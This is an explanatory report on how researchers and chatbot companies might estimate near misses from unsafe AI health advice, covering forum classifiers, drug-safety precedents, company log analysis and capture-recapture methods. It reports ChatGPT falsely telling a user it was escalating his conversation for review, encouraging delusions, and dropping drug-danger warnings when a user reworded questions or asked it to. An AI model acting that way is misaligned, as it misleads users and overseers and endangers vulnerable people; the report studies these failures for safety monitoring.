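### Why most flagged posts can be wrong

A search's precision is the share of flagged posts that are real cases, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. When real cases are rare, a search can have high recall and still return mostly false positives.

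If 1,000 of a million posts describe real near misses, a classifier with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000 posts, it adds 49,950 false cases, and fewer than 2% of the flagged posts describe real near misses.

The table shows the effect of adding a second filter and then human review. The second filter has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent of the first filter's. The reviewers accept 95% of the real cases and 1% of the others.

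| Posts remaining after | Real cases | Other posts | Precision | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| First classifier | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Second filter | 810 | 2,498 | 24% | 81% |
| Human review | 770 | 25 | 97% | 77% |

At two minutes a post, people would need about 1,700 hours to read everything the first classifier flagged, but only 110 hours to read what passed the second filter. However, the second filter misses another 90 cases.

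Two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both may accept the same vivid second-hand story. If the second filter let through 30% of the false cases instead of 5%, precision at that stage would be only about 5%. Giving the filters different questions would probably help. The first could check whether the post describes dangerous advice, and the second whether the writer or someone they know received it.

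Recall is harder to check than precision. The first classifier in the example rejects 949,150 posts, of which 100 are real cases. A random sample of 500 rejected posts would contain none of those cases about 95% of the time, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed nothing. A better check is to collect some known near misses another way, such as by reading every post made in one forum over a month, and see how many of them the classifier finds.

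Rowe and colleagues checked their filter by reviewing 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had rejected, and reported 70% precision and 97% recall. These figures correspond to 35 real cases among the flagged posts and one among the rejected posts. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it flagged. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was a real case, the filter missed about 100,000 cases, and its recall was nearer 80%. Because that estimate rests on a single miss, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 40% or close to 100%.

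### What happened when drug safety tried this

Drug-safety researchers hoped that patients' posts would reveal side effects before official reports did. WEB-RADR, a European partnership of universities, drug companies and regulators, tested the idea. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) examined millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. They looked for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible cause worth investigating, such as a drug and a symptom appearing together more often than expected. They checked the results against 200 safety signals that experts had validated and 62 changes to American drug labels.

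The posts were almost useless for this purpose. The methods scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The same methods scored between 0.55 and 0.69 on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. At best, social media gave early warning of 16% of the validated signals, compared with 33% for VigiBase. VigiBase may have had an advantage if reports like those it holds helped establish the signals.

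Part of the problem was that the software often missed or misidentified side effects in posts. Gattepaille, Hedfors Vidlin and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Evaluation of Adverse Event Recognition Systems in Twitter*, built a system to find drugs and their side effects in tweets. It had 53% precision and 52% recall on tweets held back from the collection used to develop it, but 38% and 20% on an independent collection. It missed 1,114 of the 1,396 side effects there, most often because it did not recognise the medical event or matched it to the wrong medical term. The two collections covered different drugs, and their labellers interpreted words such as "high" and "loopy" differently.

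Precision can also fall when the relevant posts are rarer. Gattepaille and colleagues tested an older method whose developers had used a collection in which 25% of posts described side effects. In the independent collection, only 1.8% did. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the first classifier in the table would have 86% precision if 25% of posts were relevant, but only 25% precision if 1.8% were. A filter that works well on r/ChatGPT therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it on a diabetes forum.

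WEB-RADR's result may not hold for better software. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, criticised the project for relying mainly on matching strings of text, which was basic even then. Language models can handle more varied wording. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* reviewed ten studies of social media and similar sources, and concluded that the models helped, particularly when researchers trained them further for the task or combined several. In one study, a model wrote artificial tweets because training examples were scarce.

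More accurate extraction addresses only part of the problem, because a model cannot recover a dose that the writer never mentioned. Posts might still not give earlier warnings, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison with VigiBase using current models to find out.

### Invented, copied and missing posts

Anyone can invent a story about a chatbot or have a chatbot write one, and screenshots are easy to edit. A link to the conversation on the company's website is better evidence, although the user may have provoked the answer on purpose. Researchers can also ask the chatbot the same question but, as in the bromide case, a dangerous answer would confirm that the hazard exists without confirming that the story is true.

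A true story can also look like many cases as people copy it. Software easily finds identical posts, but retellings are harder to match because they change the words and sometimes the details. Researchers can group posts that describe the same advice, product and outcome, then look for the earliest one. They must be careful not to merge similar accounts of separate incidents, because several independent reports are stronger evidence of a fault than one.

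Many people never post. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A search of Reddit may therefore miss many older people, who tend to take more medicines and could be harmed more by a wrong answer about combining them. Duh and colleagues similarly found that people posting reviews of atorvastatin were on average ten years younger than the patients in the FDA reports.

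Researchers also depend on what platforms let them see. Kim and colleagues had to submit a plan to Reddit and sign a data agreement. They retrieved the posts in May 2026, at least six months after people wrote them, and their search excluded deleted posts without counting them. Someone embarrassed about nearly following absurd advice might well have deleted their post by then. Rowe and colleagues used an existing collection of Reddit pages held by an organisation that some of them were affiliated with. The collection contained only some of the comments, so they excluded all comments.

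### People who describe their illness

Someone who asks about a rash on a forum has not agreed to take part in a study. The ethics board at Kim's university ruled that the project was not human-subjects research and needed no approval. The researchers still kept quotations short and altered some of them, because searching for an exact quotation can reveal its author. Rowe and colleagues wrote that a public post does not imply consent to research. They paraphrased their examples and left the original posts out of the dataset they released.

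These precautions remove some details that developers need. Kim and colleagues sometimes replaced the name of the AI tool or the medical condition with a general description, and a paraphrase loses the exact wording that may have triggered the bad answer. Researchers could instead ask the person who wrote the post what happened afterwards and whether they may pass the conversation to the company. But an unexpected message about a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode could distress that person, and contacting people would probably require a new ethics review.

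### New kinds of failure, but no rates

Forums are most useful for finding failures that nobody thought to look for. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums*, a French study comparing forum posts with official reports, found that the posts contained less information but more unexpected reactions. Something similar seems true of chatbots. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, found Reddit users complaining that ChatGPT blamed them for its own limitations, a problem few complaint forms would list.

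Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts from people grieving the loss of an AI companion, a harm missing from every expert classification they had reviewed. The posts surged within days when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and again when it retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. A company that watched forums for dangerous medical answers might get an equally early warning after an update, if users recognised the answers as wrong. One credible post would be enough reason to test the chatbot.

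Posts, like entries in an incident database, can't show how often a failure happens, because the total number of conversations is unknown. An analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts that users of the companion chatbot Replika had chosen to share found harassment, misinformation and content about self-harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a collection can't show how common these replies were or whether they led anyone to self-harm. Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Li and colleagues found that discussions of Gemini were more associated with privacy and those of Claude with security, but this may partly reflect who uses each product and what they like to discuss.

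Trends in these posts are also unreliable, partly because AI use is growing. Rowe and colleagues found that posts about harm increased over the 18 months they studied, but they had chosen the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts in the final two months, which favoured forums where complaints had recently grown. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because the company might have fixed the fault or moderators might have banned the subject.

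## Conversation logs held by chatbot companies

A forum post about bad advice usually lacks the original conversation, and its readers can't tell how many similar conversations went well. The chatbot company has both kinds of information in its conversation logs, the stored records of what users and the system wrote, so nobody is better placed to find dangerous answers.

A chatbot company is badly placed to learn what happens after a conversation ends. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that her chest pain can wait until Monday. The log may end with that answer whether her sister drives her to hospital that evening, she dies at home, or she only had indigestion.

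Logs also help only when someone searches them for the right thing. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI at first did not see how many disturbing conversations users were having. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress.

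### From stored chats to an estimate

A company that wants to know how often its chatbot wrongly reassures people with dangerous symptoms has to start with a sample, because it can't read every conversation. A random sample of conversations gives the rate per conversation. To get the rate per user, the company has to sample users and check all their chats. The rate per user will normally be higher, because people who chat a lot have more chances to get a bad answer.

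Random samples contain few rare failures. If a given failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 1.5 million would contain about one or two examples. The company could sample a larger share of health conversations and then give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

A language model then reads each sampled conversation and applies written definitions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this in two stages with conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable model rated the rest. In a test, the first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, and the others never reached the second model.

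The definitions should cover the whole conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that mental health risks can build up over hundreds of messages, and that a user can deteriorate even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. A classifier that rates one reply at a time would miss this gradual harm.

The next step is to group similar conversations, which can reveal a problem that nobody thought to define. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private information. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and uses the numbers to sort the descriptions into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary,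 and arranges the clusters under broader headings. Analysts can explore the results without reading anyone's messages.

To protect users' privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still includes private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a cluster. The minimum cluster size could hide near misses. If 30 people received the same dangerous answer about a rare medicine, their conversations might disappear from the results or end up in a large cluster about medicines in general.

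Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But a safe answer and a dangerous one can have the same topic and differ only in a number, so this test doesn't show that Clio could tell them apart. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is unlikely to be an obstacle.

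People then need to check the software's results. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions trained human reviewers as well as automatic detection. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Estimating a rate takes much less work than catching every emergency, because reviewers can check a few hundred flagged conversations and a sample of the rest.

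The last step is to correct the count for the classifier's mistakes. The company multiplies the number of flagged conversations by the classifier's precision and divides by its recall. Suppose the classifier flags 3,000 of a million conversations, with 40% precision and 80% recall. The corrected estimate is 3,000 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 1,500 cases, which is 0.15%. If recall were really 50%, the estimate would rise to 2,400. Recall is hard to measure for rare events, as the forum searches showed, so a company should publish a range of estimates.

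### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) is the source of the estimates mentioned earlier, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

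All three estimates describe the user's state. They show how many people might be especially vulnerable to a bad answer, but not how many received one.

OpenAI developed its definitions with mental health experts, but its announcement does not give the precision or recall of its detection system. OpenAI acknowledges that the system must accept some false positives to find enough real cases. Even rare false positives could inflate its estimates. If software wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 and every user sent 50 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. The real error rate may be much lower.

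In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards. The reduction was 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and in difficult conversations about other mental health problems, and about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. These estimates came from real use, but OpenAI did not publish the rate before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the number of people still at risk would be a hundred times greater in the first case.

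OpenAI did publish absolute scores on its tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the previous model met the company's standards 27% of the time and the updated model 92%. For suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

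Even experts disagree about which replies are bad. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so software that copied one clinician perfectly would still disagree with another in about a quarter of cases. Replies to medical questions with a clear answer, such as the maximum safe dose of a common medicine, should be easier to judge.

OpenAI's other publications are mostly about how people use ChatGPT. In its first report on teenagers, released in October 2026, OpenAI found that they spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI also publishes Signals, a regular series on ChatGPT use by region, age group and type of task. The company could add the rate of unsafe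 health answers to such a series without publishing any conversations.

### What Anthropic has published

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million Claude conversations and mainly reported what people used Claude for. The largest category, web and mobile app development, accounted for more than 10% of conversations. These categories don't show what state the user was in, whether Claude gave a bad answer, or what happened afterward. But Anthropic also used Clio to find conversations that its existing safety classifiers had wrongly flagged or missed. A search for near misses could use Clio in the same way.

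The study by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to near misses. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic and two elsewhere. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment, where a chatbot leads people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions against their values. This definition is broader than dangerous advice. For example, it could include a love letter that Claude wrote for someone.

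The table compares the main results of the two companies.

| Source | What the analysts looked for | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | User's state |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | User's state |
| OpenAI | Replies below the company's standards | 65% to 80% fewer after an update | Bad answers, without an absolute rate |
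| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 conversations | User's state |
| Sharma and colleagues | Replies that could severely distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | Bad answers |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% of conversations | Outcome |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% of conversations | Outcome |

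The figures for the two companies aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted users and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations.

A reply counted as a severe distortion if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, 0.076% would be 76,000. About 5% of conversations about health and wellness showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, a higher rate than for most topics. That 5% also includes people who repeatedly asked Claude to make decisions for them, even if the advice was medically sound, so it is not the share of conversations that contained dangerous medical advice.

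The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level unless the human chose "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise rates.

Subtracting the bad outcomes from the bad answers doesn't give the number of near misses, because a conversation with no sign of an outcome may have ended in harm that the user never mentioned. The researchers also searched for outcomes after both moderate and severe problems, so the 0.048% with bad outcomes is not a subset of the 0.076% with severe problems.

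### What users write afterwards

A user's later messages are the best evidence in a log of what happened to them. The user may return with new symptoms, report that a doctor disagreed with the chatbot, or ask how to undo something. The table gives invented examples.

| Later message | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The pharmacist wouldn't sell me those two together" | An intercepted near miss | Whether the user bought them elsewhere |
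| "My doctor says that's wrong, so I never started" | A near miss | Whether the doctor knew exactly what the chatbot had advised |
| "I've already taken it, how do I undo this?" | The user followed the advice | Whether any harm followed |
| "The swelling is worse today" | A possible harm event | Whether it would have got worse anyway |
| "I did what you said and feel fine" | Good advice, or a near miss that the user hasn't recognised | Whether the advice was safe |

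Sharma and colleagues used this kind of evidence to find their two outcomes. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Other users showed signs of a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription because of it. Most of these users still held the belief, so a search for regret alone would have missed them.

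The researchers think the true rates are higher, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They also looked at each conversation separately, so someone who asks about a rash on Monday and reports in a new chat on Thursday that it has spread would look like two unrelated people. A company could link the chats through the user's account if it still had both.

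Ratings are a poor substitute for these messages. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Users who had come to believe something false because of Claude also gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted against their values gave much lower ratings, probably because many had noticed something was wrong.

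Some users try to report a failure through the chatbot itself. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised that the chatbot had been encouraging his delusions for nearly a month, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. A simple search of the logs for requests to report something to the company would find messages like his, and might reveal near misses that nobody reported through the proper form.

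To learn whether an answer made users' symptoms worse, a company would need a comparison group, because sick people often return with worse symptoms whatever answer they got. It could match users who received an unsafe answer with others who asked similar questions and received a safe one. If 6% of the first group and 2% of the second returned within a week with worse symptoms (invented figures), the unsafe answers might account for the difference of 4 percentage points. The company could also ask a random sample of users a few days later whether they followed the advice and whether anyone stopped them. This would reach some users who had no reason to return.

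### Warnings in one user's log

The chat log of the 19-year-old Californian student mentioned earlier, who died after consulting ChatGPT about combining drugs, shows how many warnings can build up before anyone records an injury. He had discussed drugs with ChatGPT for 18 months before his fatal overdose in May 2025. His mother found the conversations when she opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details. She gave the logs to SFGATE, which based *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) on them.

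In the first of these conversations, in November 2023, ChatGPT refused to help and directed him to a health professional. He replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page. The refusal would pass most tests, but his reply suggested that he meant to go ahead anyway. SFGATE reports that in later conversations ChatGPT gave him detailed guidance and encouragement, sometimes after he had reworded a question.

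Two weeks before his death, a friend used his account to ask for help with a possible overdose. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get medical care, but its answers became less cautious over the next ten hours. When he described a new symptom and asked it not to discuss the dangers because he didn't want to worry, ChatGPT told him the symptom was probably temporary.

The effects wore off and he survived. Craig Smollin, the poison centre doctor, told SFGATE that he would not have answered that question without discussing the dangers. If Smollin is right, the reassurance was a near miss, because the symptom could have been an early sign of a fatal overdose. OpenAI had the reply in its records two weeks before the death. A reviewer who saw only that reply might have thought it fairly harmless, but it was alarming given the emergency earlier in the same conversation.

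An automatic search could look for this sequence of an emergency, further questions about drugs and a request to leave out the warnings. But many people may have had similar conversations and come to no harm, and one case chosen because of a death can't show how well the sequence predicts death. OpenAI could find out how common the sequence is by counting the accounts in which it occurs.

His mother believes that ChatGPT contributed greatly to his death by encouraging his drug use and giving him a false sense of security, though she accepts that he chose to take the drugs. How much the final conversation contributed is uncertain. ChatGPT warned him that what he was considering was dangerous, but then told him how he might do it if he met a certain condition. The toxicology report showed that he had not met it. He may also have taken something stronger than he had told the chatbot.

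OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record. A spokesperson called the death "a heartbreaking situation" and said OpenAI's models are designed to respond to sensitive questions with care, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage users to seek help from other people. She added that the company was continuing to improve how the models recognise and respond to distress.

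### Missing conversations and outside checks

Even chatbot companies don't have every relevant conversation. Users can delete chats or open temporary ones, and people asking about embarrassing medical problems or illegal drugs have more reason than most to do so. People also switch between chatbots, so one company may have the dangerous answer while another has the message about what happened next. Companies also don't keep every remaining conversation indefinitely. Sharma and colleagues could not use ordinary Claude conversations to study changes over a year because Anthropic keeps them for a limited time. They instead used conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer but which may contain more problems than usual.

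Companies also decide what counts as a bad answer. OpenAI decides which replies meet its standards, and it warns that changes to its definitions and methods may make future estimates hard to compare with past ones. A company that narrowed its definition could report fewer bad answers even if its chatbot had not improved. It could guard against this by applying the old and new definitions to the same sample and publishing both results.

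Outsiders can test a chatbot but can't check what happens to real users. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, researchers at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, which received no alerts.

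According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the tests might have ended before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts long enough for the controls to start, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing how often it sends alerts for real accounts and how long they take.

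Outsiders can also test the methods on public collections of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues have run Clio on two of these, WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat, and Sharma and colleagues have released the prompts for their classifiers. Anyone with enough computing power could apply those prompts to WildChat, add questions about dangerous medical advice and later corrections, and publish results that others could replicate. The rates would not apply to chatbots in general, because WildChat contains many requests for help with image generators and many LMSYS users were testing what the models could do.

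The logs that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have should include the visible messages, the instructions that the company adds to every conversation, and what the system remembers from earlier chats, because the chatbot's answer may depend on all three. In the Californian case, SFGATE reported that the student had filled ChatGPT's memory of his past conversations, so someone who typed his last question into a new account might get a very different reply.

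Users can also share their own logs, as Brooks did. When Adler analysed the conversation, he found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Morrin and colleagues propose a larger scheme in which clinicians would invite patients to donate their transcripts, ideally linked to hospital admissions, medication changes and other health records. Doctors could then compare what the chatbot wrote with what happened to the patient. To find near misses as well, the scheme would have to recruit people who asked a chatbot for advice but never became patients.

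## Estimating how many cases go unrecorded

No channel records every near miss, so a count from any one channel means little without an estimate of how many it missed. One way to estimate this is to multiply the chances of a case passing each step between a bad answer and a record. Another is to compare two incomplete lists and see how often the same case appears on both.

### Multiplying along the chain

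The calculation along the chain uses this formula:

Expected records = conversations × share with an unsafe answer × share of those answers that users follow × share of those that cause injury × share of injuries that someone records

Suppose people ask a chatbot for advice in a million conversations, and 5% of these contain an unsafe answer. (All the inputs in this example are invented.) If users follow 10% of the 50,000 unsafe answers, 5,000 people act on bad advice. If 1% of them are injured as a result, and 5% of those 50 injuries reach a public record, the record gains two or three cases.

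The other 49,950 unsafe answers are near misses. In 45,000 cases the user didn't follow the advice, and in 4,950 the user followed it but was not injured. That is 999 near misses for every injury, compared with 300 in the highest hospital estimate, but the ratio comes entirely from the invented inputs.

The table shows what happens when one input changes tenfold.

| Change | Unsafe answers | Followed | Injuries | Near misses | Expected records |
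|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 49,950 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% of conversations have an unsafe answer | 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 4,995 | 0.25 |
| Users follow 1% of unsafe answers | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 49,995 | 0.25 |
| 10% of followed answers cause injury | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 49,500 | 25 |
| 50% of injuries reach a record | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 49,950 | 25 |

The number of records would fall by the same amount whether the chatbot became ten times safer or its users became ten times more sceptical, but there would be about 5,000 near misses in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

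Such small counts also vary by chance. The database would contain no cases about 8% of the time if 2.5 records were expected, and 78% of the time if 0.25 were expected.

Working backwards from the records is riskier. An analyst would divide the 2.5 records by the product of the last three shares (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05) to get 50,000 conversations with unsafe answers. If each share could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The top of that range is 1.35 million conversations with unsafe answers, which is impossible because there are only one million conversations in total.

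Each share also has to describe the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose doctors read all 50,000 unsafe answers and judge that following them would injure 1% of people on average. If users follow 5,000 of the answers, that rate gives 50 injuries. But suppose half the answers are absurd and half are believable, and users follow 1% of the absurd ones and 19% of the believable ones, still 5,000 in total. If the absurd advice injures 1.9% of those who follow it and the believable advice 0.1%, there will be about 10 injuries. If those two injury rates are swapped, there will be about 90.

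### How often answers are unsafe

Researchers have measured the share of unsafe answers more thoroughly than the other inputs. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots and had doctors judge all 888 answers. The questions came from common web searches, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The doctors did not know which chatbot had written which answer. They marked an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

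By that test, 5.0% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unsafe, compared with 13.1% from Llama (mostly version 3.1) and 13.5% from GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash came in between. Almost all the answers date from late 2024, and the companies have since replaced all four models.

These rates are uncertain even for the old models. Only one doctor judged each question. Claude's 5% amounts to 11 answers, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 3% and 9%. The researchers also left out questions that asked only for knowledge, because advice is more dangerous to act on, so a sample of all health questions might have produced a smaller share of unsafe answers.

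Draelos and colleagues estimated that chatbots give American patients more than two million unsafe answers a month. They started from a figure of 43 million patients who ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, counted one question for each, and multiplied by 5%. They did not estimate how many patients followed the answers or came to harm.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. These ran from December 2022 to February 2026 and included 15,555 conversations about health, with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.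 It was 8% to 12% for general health information, but 40% to 48% for questions about a medical condition and its care.

Part of the gap between these figures and Claude's 5% may come from counting conversations instead of answers. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with five answers would have a 23% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer.

The standard was also different, since many high-risk replies failed to refer the user to a professional or encouraged too much reliance on ChatGPT, and only some of these would count as near misses. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. But people looking for faults in flagged conversations tend to find them, and the check could not measure how many unsafe replies the Google model had missed. The donated histories also did not include health outcomes.

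Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then rescored 5,657 of the conversations, giving the Google model a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. The share of answers judged unsafe therefore depends partly on how much the reviewer knows about the user.

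### Whether people follow the advice

Nobody seems to have measured what share of unsafe health answers people follow. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found that studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's medical advice relied largely on what participants said they intended to do. In experiments, people were less inclined to follow a chatbot than a doctor. User surveys have asked whether people followed AI advice, but not whether a clinician would have considered that advice unsafe.

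Evidence about other kinds of advice is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed participants' actual decisions about how to donate money after they talked to a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

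Self-reports may exaggerate a chatbot's influence. Someone who was going to see a doctor anyway can truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to see one. The donation experiment could understate a chatbot's influence on health decisions, because people may have firmer views about charity than about what to do for a strange rash.

The share of unsafe answers that people follow probably also depends on the kind of advice. People can follow a false reassurance by doing nothing, so they may follow answers that miss a danger more often than other unsafe answers. A single figure such as 10% would hide this difference, and the true average could easily be 2% or 40%. The share of followed answers that cause injury is equally uncertain.

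### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture does not require knowing these shares. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish than the biologists have caught. Two lists of near misses can replace the two catches.

Suppose one list has 200 cases and another has 150, with 10 cases on both (invented figures). Together they contain 340 different cases. One in 15 of the cases on the second list also appears on the first. If the first list catches one in 15 of all cases, there must be 15 × 200, or 3,000. This simple calculation tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use the Chapman formula instead:

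Estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the two lists, and m is the number on both. The estimated total is 201 × 151 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 2,758, so about 2,400 cases are on neither list. The 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 1,300 to 4,200, because only ten cases are on both lists.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to appear on the second. News-driven databases often violate this assumption because their editors draw on the same articles and sometimes copy from each other. If the editors of the second list copied 40 more cases from the first, the second list would grow to 190 cases and the overlap to 50. The estimate would fall from 2,758 to 752, even though the real number of cases had not changed.

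Every case must also have the same chance of getting onto a given list. For example, 3,000 near misses might include 100 dramatic cases and 2,900 dull ones. If two independent lists each caught half of the dramatic cases and 2% of the dull ones, each list would have 108 cases, with about 26 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 450. Near misses that nobody noticed have no chance of getting onto either list, so the method cannot count them.

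Matching cases correctly is hard when records are anonymous. One list might describe a woman who nearly stopped taking her heart tablets, while the other gives only a date and "ChatGPT". If the researchers failed to recognise five of the ten shared cases, the estimate would rise to more than 5,000. If they mistook separate cases for the same one, the estimate would be too low.

A poison centre's calls and a survey of chatbot users would make a better pair of lists than two news databases. The lists would have to cover the same region and period, and researchers would need enough personal detail to match cases between them. Getting that detail could be difficult, since privacy rules prevented the Danish researchers from even describing individual psychiatric patients. The lists might not be fully independent either, because people who rang the poison centre might remember the episode better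 when surveyed.

### Bird strikes and drug reactions

Wei and Heim cite the biologist Richard Dolbeer's estimate that the national reporting system captured 91% of collisions between wildlife, mostly birds, and American commercial aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* shows that this estimate covers only airports certified for passenger service, from 2009 to 2013. For civil aviation as a whole, the figure was 47%, according to General Aviation News' *Wildlife strike reporting on the rise* (2015).

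An earlier report, *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009), shows how to estimate such a figure. Using data mostly from the 1990s, researchers compared the national database with records kept by a few airlines and airports, and found that it contained only about 20% of the known collisions. For 2004 to 2008, Dolbeer assumed that the collision rate at 27 airports with well-run wildlife programmes was the true rate everywhere. On that basis, the database held about 39% of collisions at passenger airports. The 39% estimate would be too high if the 27 airports had missed some collisions, and too low if they had more birds than other airports.

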